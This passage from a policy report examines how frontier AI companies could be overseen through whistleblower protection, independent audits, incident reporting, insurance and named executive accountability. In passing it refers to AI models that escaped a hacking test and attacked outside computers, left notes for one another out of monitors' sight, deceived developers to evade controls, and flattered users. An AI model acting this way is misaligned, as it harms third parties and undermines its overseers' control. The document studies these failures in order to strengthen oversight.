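A dispute that began soon afterwards makes the picture less clear. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

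In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If conduct that was normal a month ago can get people fired, they write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The public evidence does not show which side is right about the dismissals. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, employees who are unsure what they may say, and to whom, have a reason to withhold warnings.

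## Who should check AI companies from outside?

If employees have reasons to keep quiet, outsiders need another way to learn what a company knows about its models. As of December 2026, no law in force requires a frontier AI company to let an auditor examine its safety practices. Illinois will require this from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by December 31, 2026. The value of these audits will depend largely on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and who reads the result.

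### Disclosure in California and New York, audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, rely on disclosure. Both cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that the company only has to describe its own policy and doesn't have to have an audit.

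The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of this and adds a yearly audit from January 1, 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking.

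Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so even the state has no automatic right to the full report. The company chooses what to redact but must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is true, but the auditor mainly checks whether the company follows a framework it wrote itself, so a company that promises little will pass easily. The detailed assessment of internal controls may be more useful, since it has to cover whether the senior staff responsible for those controls have real power. An auditor with that task at OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked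 who was able to stop a hacking test.

The penalties are small. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the audit rule covers, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

### Europe's rules and models that stay inside the company

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign agree to have independent evaluators test a new model, unless the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The company picks the evaluators and reports the results to the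 European Commission's AI Office. Meta declined to sign in 2025, though the Act still applies to it.

The European Commission has stronger powers than any US state. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents under the EU AI Act, and to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

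It is less clear whether these rules cover a model that a company uses only internally. The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A regulator might argue that a model that writes the code for a product sold in Europe is essential to that product. But a research prototype like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face would probably fall outside the rules.

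This is a serious gap if companies keep their strongest models for themselves, as some of their staff expect. California and Illinois do better because they require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and Illinois exempts the summaries from freedom-of-information requests.

### The White House accord

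On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

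The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. As in Illinois, the audit measures a company against its own intentions.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They will set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors will therefore start about a month before the minimum standards are due, and they have no deadline to finish.

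Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them. Schellman sells AI audits and would benefit from formal standards, but the published commitments do leave these points open.

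The federal government also tests some models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May to allow this testing, and in June an executive order set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. A government tester doesn't depend on a fee from the company, but the company can refuse a voluntary test.

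| | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | What may the checker see? | Who reads the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | No outside check required | – | – | The public and the state read the company's own reports |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The company | The company | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | The company in full; the public and the state with redactions |
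| EU code of practice | The company | The company | Enough of the model to test it | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Evaluation by the European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The model, possibly including source code | The Commission |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board |

### How these checks compare with those that worked

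The best evidence on audits comes from the pollution experiment in Gujarat. It supports having someone other than the client choose the checker, pay the checker from a common fund and re-check a random share of the work. Only the Commission's own evaluations come close to the first two practices, and none of these schemes requires random re-checks.

Illinois's rule about fees helps less than it seems to, because it protects an auditor's current fee but not its future work. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from an AI company and hopes to keep the work for five years. A harsh first report would put the other $8 million at risk. If the company were 50% likely to switch auditors after a harsh report, the auditor would lose $4 million on average by being honest, or twice its annual fee. The law doesn't stop a company from switching every year until it finds an auditor it likes. It requires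 the lead auditor to sign the report but sets no penalty for carelessness.

Illinois could fix much of this with a common fund much like Gujarat's. The state will already charge each large developer a share of the cost of running the law. It could add the cost of audits to that charge and assign the auditors itself.

In Illinois, a company that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, so an auditor who finds such a failure gives the Attorney General grounds to sue. That is one advantage over the White House accord, under which an auditor's findings go to directors who also have to think about the company's share price.

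### A proposal for auditing the whole company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme, in which outside experts would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

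Since audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the conclusions. Suppose a company says it monitors all its hacking tests:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. She might try out the monitor and accept the company's word that it was always switched on.
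- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. The auditor might compare the records of tests with those of the monitor, and interview the staff who ran them.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take still less for granted. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception, such as a company deleting some tests from its records.

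They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They do not think the two highest levels are feasible yet. The labels would help with a problem Desai raises, that customers may mistake a narrow audit for a general endorsement. But AAL-1 seems a weak place to start. An AAL-1 auditor at OpenAI in early July could have found that the company's monitors worked well and missed that nobody had applied them to the hacking tests.

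Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to state its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold, because AI systems change so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Thorough periodic reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as safety culture. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor for changes between reviews. Illinois's yearly audit looks slow by comparison. Anthropic revised its framework several times in 2026, so an auditor could easily report on rules the company had already replaced.

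To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would make them disclose financial ties and standardise their contracts so that companies cannot choose an auditor for its leniency. A body modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the body's standards.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and some for a company that insures AI, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The proposal draws on practices from industries where audits have a mixed record, and nobody has yet shown that auditing an AI company in this way prevents accidents.

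Evaluators have since asked for more access than most auditors get. In September 2026, after several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, speak to staff in private and report directly to the board. The company could remove sensitive information before publication, but only for limited reasons and by a deadline. Evaluators would also need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if their findings embarrass the company.

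The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack fell well short of these conditions, since OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine and publish.

### Who investigates when something goes wrong?

METR, the evaluation group whose staff took part in that inquiry, has called for independent investigation of serious AI incidents. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter likewise asks companies to let evaluators examine any significant incident of real-world harm. A company that agrees to this voluntarily can also limit the questions.

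An outside body could instead work like the NTSB, which investigates US plane crashes. Its investigators decide what to examine, can demand records and testimony, and publish what they find. A similar body for AI could have asked whom OpenAI's internal team told about the message board in May, and who approved the restart on July 7. Such a body would require legislation and staff who understand both AI training and accident investigation.

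Investigators also need to hear about incidents. New York and Illinois will give companies 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and California gives them 15 days. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. In Illinois, and in almost the same words in the other two states, it covers four situations:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
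2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

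The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the duty to report it would depend on the fourth situation. OpenAI's models broke out of a test, but lawyers could argue over whether they deceived anyone in doing so and whether a hacking test is the kind of test the law excludes. Legislators could have avoided this uncertainty by requiring a report whenever a model gains access to someone else's computers without permission.

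Aviation learned a great deal from near misses that pilots reported in confidence, and a reporting law that mainly covers injuries will miss the equivalent events in AI. But widening the definition of a reportable incident could discourage companies from reporting, because in Illinois the reports go to the Attorney General, who is also the only official who can sue for penalties. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems work well for both punishment and learning, which suggests separating the two. Companies would have to report serious harm to a regulator, while a separate body with no power to punish would collect reports of near misses.

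That second body would also need to quickly pass on what it learned. Illinois's agency will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents only once a year, starting in January 2029. A company could therefore wait a year to learn of a danger that a rival had already encountered.

### What insurers could price

An insurer has a reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays if the audit is wrong. If insurers chose the auditors, AI companies could not pick lenient ones. This depends on whether insurers can price the risk, which they can do much better for small, frequent losses than for catastrophes.

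Suppose 10,000 businesses use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of a mistake that costs $100,000. If the mistakes are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $10 million, and will rarely pay more than $12 million, so it could fairly safely charge each business about $1,200. But if all 10,000 businesses use the same model, a single flaw could cause the mistake at all of them at once. If the chance of that is 1% per year, the average annual cost is still $10 million, but the insurer would owe nothing in most years and $1 billion in any year it happened.

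Insurers and auditors are already working on the easier kind of risk. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' association AICPA and the AI insurance company AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a business's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

Catastrophes are harder to price because insurers have so little data on them. If a $100 billion disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the average loss would be $100 million a year, but at 1 in 20 it would be $5 billion. Ten years without a disaster would barely help an insurer tell which chance was right, since a run that long would happen 99% of the time at 1 in 1,000 and 60% of the time at 1 in 20.

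Even an insurer that knew how likely a loss was might not have the money to cover it. By Trout's estimate, commercial insurers could cover roughly $20 billion of a $100 billion loss. In the US nuclear industry, each site has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool of around $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any costs beyond that. The operators split the pool across more than 90 reactors. If the six signatories of the White House accord shared a pool of the same size equally, each would owe about $2.7 billion.

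Compulsory insurance could still make AI companies pay for the more ordinary risks and give them a reason to accept inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggest smaller steps. When insurers ask to exclude AI risks from their policies, they want governments to decide quickly, so that everyone knows what is covered. They also want governments to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

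Lawsuits have the same limit as insurance, since a company cannot pay more than it has. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights unchanged. An audit report could help victims, because a company that ignored a written warning would find it hard to claim that it took reasonable care. That gives a company a reason to act on the report, but also to prefer an auditor who writes vaguely.

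### Objections to outside audits

Few people are qualified to audit AI companies. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could combine their skills in one audit. The shortage might help a little at first, since an auditor with few rivals has less to fear from an angry client. But it also makes auditors attractive recruits for the companies they audit, so waiting periods before auditors can join those companies matter more than in a larger profession.

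Companies also worry, reasonably, that auditors will leak secrets, because a stolen model could itself be dangerous. On-site review reduces the risk, but an auditor who cannot take notes leaves little for anyone else to re-check. As a compromise, the auditor's notes could stay on the company's premises, where a second auditor could later compare them with the evidence. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This needs care, since the investigators at OpenAI had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack.

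A more basic objection is that auditors have no agreed standards to apply. Under SB 315, they must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these come from other fields and offer little guidance on testing a frontier model. The accord leaves the companies to develop standards together, which makes it easy for them to choose ones they already meet. This objection is strongest against audits that declare a company safe. An auditor doesn't need an agreed standard of safety to check whether the company monitored every test it said it monitored, or whether the person who could supposedly stop a release has ever done so. Audits could begin with factual questions like these while the standards develop.

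Audits might also burden small firms. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company at Illinois's threshold, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. The threshold spares the start-up, but also exempts it even if it trains a very dangerous model. A rule based only on a model's abilities would close that gap, and a subsidy could perhaps help small developers pay for audits. Complying with several sets of rules can also cost more than complying with one, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. So far the extra cost looks modest, since Latham & Watkins expects companies that comply in California and New York to need only small adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit.

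Finally, the companies may come to influence whoever oversees the auditors. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, and the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. An AI regulator would face the same danger, especially if its staff came from the companies and hoped to return to them. Publishing audit reports would help, because outsiders could then see when a regulator ignored an unfavorable one. Companies would also find it harder to influence several regulators than one.

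Illinois's law allows a company to follow federal rules instead if the state agency finds that they include equivalent audits and incident reporting. The White House accord does not seem to qualify, because it is a voluntary promise and does not mention reporting incidents to a regulator. Illinois may also have to defend its audits in court, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

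## How can responsibility inside an AI company be made clear?

An outside auditor will learn little by asking who could have stopped a hacking test if the company never decided who had that authority. In some other industries, the law makes companies decide who is responsible. British banks must tell their regulators which executive is responsible for what, European drug makers must have a named expert sign off every batch, and airlines must appoint a manager who has the duty to run a safe operation and the money to do it.

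### Named executives in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wrote in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in banks in March 2016 and later spread to most financial firms.

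Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a statement of responsibilities listing the duties that person answers for. The firm also draws up a map of how these duties fit together. Some duties, including responsibility for the firm's whistleblowing arrangements, must always be assigned to someone. Firms themselves certify each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

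A senior manager must take "reasonable steps" to control her part of the business, including work she delegates, but she is not automatically at fault when something goes wrong. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. According to the law firm Linklaters, regulators fined the bank £48.5 million, and the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready to run the system, but had not found out what the assurance was based on. An AI executive who takes a team's word that models cannot get out of a test environment would be making a similar mistake.

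### What the regime changed

Regulators have seldom punished anyone under these rules. By the end of 2020, the FCA had finished 18 investigations of senior managers. One led to a fine or public censure, one to a ban and one to a formal undertaking, and the other 15 ended without formal action. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024), another law firm, counted 32 more closed cases from 2022 to 2024 and found that the FCA acted in only two cases in that time. Investigations are also slow. Ashurst reports that the 101 investigations the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 took 62 months on average.

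Several recent cases are about withholding information from the regulator. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* reports that the FCA fined the head of the payments company Wise £350,000 in 2024 for not telling it about a tax penalty. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine Fuenmayor, who runs a small investment bank, £99,600 for not disclosing a US disciplinary case. He is contesting the decision. Cases about poor management are rarer, perhaps because it is harder to prove that someone managed badly than that they knew a fact and withheld it.

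The regime might have prevented misconduct, so the small number of punishments does not prove that it failed. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers said it had improved behaviour, but the PRA urged caution because these people were answering their own regulator. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms the PRA supervises. A separate survey of bank staff is a little more persuasive. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. However, the survey had no comparison group, and it included a wider range of staff over time.

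Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024). Some saw more careful decisions and better records under the UK's accountability rules, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves. As the rules took effect, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior posts, but Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought the rules had done little harm to recruitment.

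The regime's most practical benefit may be that regulators know whom to ask. After important meetings, the PRA increasingly asks a firm to name the senior manager who will deal with each problem. About 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

The government and both regulators now want to halve the cost of complying. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to repeal the detailed law on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own rules. Firms had complained that they had to update the statements for small changes such as temporary cover. Some respondents warned that responsibilities could be diluted without the statutory rules.

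In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 less senior staff, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*. Firms could also fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The FCA expects the changes to save firms £229.9 million a year but acknowledges that less oversight could raise risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* share that worry.

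The authorities intend to keep the requirement to name senior managers and their duties, which is the part an AI company would most need. A law for AI companies could start with the dozen or so people who make the important decisions and leave out the annual certificates for everyone else.

### A signature for every batch

Under European law, a drug manufacturer must have a "qualified person", an expert with a relevant degree and practical experience. The manufacturer cannot sell a batch of medicine until she has certified that the batch was made and checked according to the law and the product's licence. She may rely on colleagues' tests, but must be satisfied that the system behind them works. The authorities can suspend her if she neglects her duties.

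The person who certifies a batch of medicine only has to decide whether it meets an approved specification. Nobody has an approved specification for a safe AI model, so a person who had to certify that a model was safe would either be guessing or be signing because everyone else seemed content.

An AI company could still use signatures for narrower claims. Before a hacking test, one person might certify that monitoring is on, that somebody is on call, and that staff know of no way for the models to reach the internet. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had no monitors reading its models' reasoning. Someone who had to certify that those monitors were on would have had to notice that they were missing.

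Signing can become a habit, especially if the signer is busy and has always approved before. Inspectors also visit drug factories, so it is hard to say how much of the safety of European medicines is due to the qualified person and how much to the inspectors.

### A manager who controls the budget

European airlines must appoint an "accountable manager" with the authority to ensure that the company can pay for all its activities and carry them out to the required standard. The US equivalent, an "accountable executive", must control the money and the staff. A safety director who needs someone else's approval to hire each new inspector could not fill this role.

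The same person answers for the airline's safety management system, a routine for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Suppose pilots keep reporting that they come in too fast at one airport. The airline estimates how dangerous this is, changes the approach procedure, and checks flight data to see whether planes are coming in more slowly. If they aren't, it tries something else.

The FAA extended this requirement from airlines to aircraft manufacturers in 2024. Boeing already had a voluntary system when a door plug blew off one of its planes that January, which shows that having a system doesn't guarantee that workers on the factory floor follow it.

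An airline's accountable manager can pay for safety but also wants the planes to leave on time. A medicine manufacturer's qualified person has less reason to hurry and can block a batch, but has no budget to fix the cause of a defect. An AI company would do better to have both roles, held by different people.

### Who may stop the work?

Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI safety staff report through managers who are not responsible for release dates. They would also give safety staff the authority to delay or halt a release, and the people in charge of shipping it could not overrule them. The company would record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up a separate chain of command.

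OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows why responsibility needs to be clear. Some of its expert testers thought that a new version of ChatGPT's model felt slightly off. The measured tests and trials with users looked good, so OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later called the release the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a launch. The testers had been free to speak, but OpenAI gave their impression less weight than the test and trial results.

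Stop authority also depends on what happens to people who use it. Suppose pausing a test costs $1 million and would prevent a possible $100 million accident. A responder who thinks the chance of an accident is 5% should pause, because the expected loss from continuing is $5 million. Yet even if her estimate is right, 19 out of 20 such pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. If a company treats those pauses as mistakes, its responders will soon learn to wait for proof. A company that lets on-call staff advise against stopping, as OpenAI did in June 2026, should check whether they have learned to wait for proof.

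When a worker on Toyota's assembly line sees a problem, they pull a cord and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they cannot solve the problem quickly. Pulling the cord has long been so routine that it takes no courage. AI companies could track how often staff ask for a pause, and treat a year without any requests as a cause for concern.

Whoever approves a restart should be someone whose own deadline does not depend on the answer.

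### What AI companies have now

At OpenAI, a staff Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation. Executives decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the business. This is strong stop authority on paper, but Kolter would not tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever used it, because its proceedings are confidential.

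Anthropic's chief executive makes decisions jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, to that role. He knows the models very well but has an obvious interest in research moving quickly. The EU's voluntary code of practice instead recommends that companies give the monitoring of serious risks to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

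Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exercises power mainly by choosing directors. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees would eventually choose most of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A trust of this kind can influence what sort of company Anthropic becomes over several years, but it is poorly placed to intervene in a single test at short notice.

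Google DeepMind relies on internal councils led by senior staff. xAI said in 2025 that it intended to name a "risk owner" for each major type of danger, but it did not name anyone in the document it published. This plan is the industry's closest equivalent to a British statement of responsibilities.

No public record shows any of these committees stopping a release that the executives wanted. When Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI paused some of its training, the companies presented these as their own decisions, and neither described a committee overruling anyone. The committees may be weak, may agree with the executives, or may get their way before a dispute becomes public. Companies could help outsiders tell which is true by publishing how many releases each committee reviewed, delayed or changed in a year, which would not reveal technical secrets.

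A board's legal powers may also be weaker in practice than they seem. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, so they may have wanted to protect the sale, but loyalty to Altman and the board's vague explanation could explain the threat just as well. In either case, a board that wants to use its powers in an emergency needs staff who understand its reasons.

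### People who raise the alarm

In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

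Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers, and this is most often possible in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. However, health care differs from other industries in other ways, and the study could only include frauds that somebody discovered. It also provides little direct evidence about safety, where there may be no stolen money to share. Rewards paid from fines would also be small. A fifth of Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation would be $200,000, which is not much for a senior AI researcher who expects never to work in the industry again.

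Companies can make it financially risky for employees to speak up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company for life, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. After Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements.

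California's SB 53 now gives some AI employees legal protection. It prohibits retaliation against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it on what they are doing about the report. But these rights belong to employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not have them. The threshold of catastrophic risk is also high, and someone who had seen only models leaving notes for one another in May 2026 could hardly have been confident of meeting it.

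In Europe, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees.

Britain's banking regime, unlike these laws, requires a named senior manager to answer for how the firm treats whistleblowers. Huw Jones reported that the first person punished under the regime was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to find out who wrote letters criticising a colleague. An AI company could make a director who does not work for the chief executive responsible for how it treats whistleblowers.

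### Bonuses that can be taken back

Banks also use pay to make senior people care about problems that appear late. They hold back part of a bonus for years and can cancel it if something goes wrong (malus), or demand the return of money already paid (clawback). The most senior British bankers waited up to seven years for the last part of a bonus until regulators shortened the period in October 2025.

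Banks use these powers. From 2014 to 2018, firms reported cutting the pay of someone responsible after nearly 400 serious risk events, although the PRA could not show that the senior managers' rules had made such cuts larger or more frequent. It is less certain that the prospect of a cut makes people more careful. In a laboratory experiment that the Bank of England published in 2018, participants took fewer risks when they could lose a bonus through malus, but this effect weakened or disappeared when they had to reach a target to get the bonus. Lilian Chan and colleagues reported in 2015 that US companies that adopted clawback for misstated accounts did less of the manipulation it covered but more of another kind, such as cutting research spending to improve the year's profit. The multitask model would predict this, since the companies had penalised only one of two ways to reach the same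 profit figure.

For AI executives, the conditions for losing deferred shares matter more than the length of the deferral. If executives lost shares whenever a serious incident occurred, they would have a reason to keep incidents quiet. It would be better if they lost shares for concealing an incident or ignoring a documented warning.

Shares may discourage staff from raising an alarm. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in 2016 that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowers. This is consistent with the options keeping employees quiet, but doesn't prove that they did.

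An engineer might own $4 million in shares outright and be due another $3 million only if she stays. If her public warning lowers the share price by 2%, she loses $140,000. If the company dismisses her, she loses the whole $3 million. Most of the pressure on her therefore comes from the shares she has not yet received. A company that wanted to hear warnings could promise in her contract that she will receive those shares even if it dismisses her after a safety report made in good faith. Lawyers would argue about whether she acted in good faith, but she would be in a much stronger position than without the promise.

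### Scapegoats, paperwork and silence

Naming one person as responsible can give everyone else an excuse. US prosecutors charged only one individual over the 737 MAX, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Many people above and around him were involved in the decisions that made the plane dangerous. A junior "head of AI safety" with no budget and no power over releases would be an easy scapegoat. The airline rule guards well against this because it puts the responsibility on someone who controls the money. Companies can also remain liable alongside the person, as TSB did, with a fine almost 600 times as large as Abarca's.

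The complaint about defensive paperwork has more evidence, since Hickman and Brener heard it from people who work under the regime. Some of that paperwork is useful, because investigators would want a written reason for restarting a test. It becomes wasteful when managers write mainly to show that they were not at fault. A regulator can discourage this by asking for a few records of real decisions and leaving out minor changes, as British firms have requested.

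The most serious objection to making responsibility clear is that blame stops people from reporting mistakes. In a study of eight hospital units published in 1996, the management scholar Amy Edmondson found that the better-run teams recorded more drug errors, though she had expected fewer. She concluded that nurses on those teams were more willing to report mistakes because they did not expect punishment.

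Aviation rules treat the person who reports a mistake differently from the person responsible for the system. A 2014 European regulation prevents airlines from punishing employees for honest mistakes they report, but it does not protect wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. The accountable manager still has to show that the airline reads the reports and acts on them.

An AI company could apply the same rule to an engineer who finds that she accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. If she reports it that evening, the company thanks her, fixes the connection and does not reduce her pay. The executive responsible for containment then has to explain why one person's mistake was enough to expose the environment, and what has changed since. If the executive cannot explain this, or knew about an earlier mistake and did nothing, she should lose her bonus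 or her job. The rule would not protect an engineer who disconnected the monitor on purpose to finish sooner.

Barkett and colleagues doubt that accountability rules alone would be enough, because organisations can drift into danger while everyone follows the rules. A named executive may come to accept odd behaviour from models, just as NASA's engineers accepted damaged seals, and sign off on it in good faith. But if she is named, a worried colleague at least knows whom to tell, and someone has to reply.
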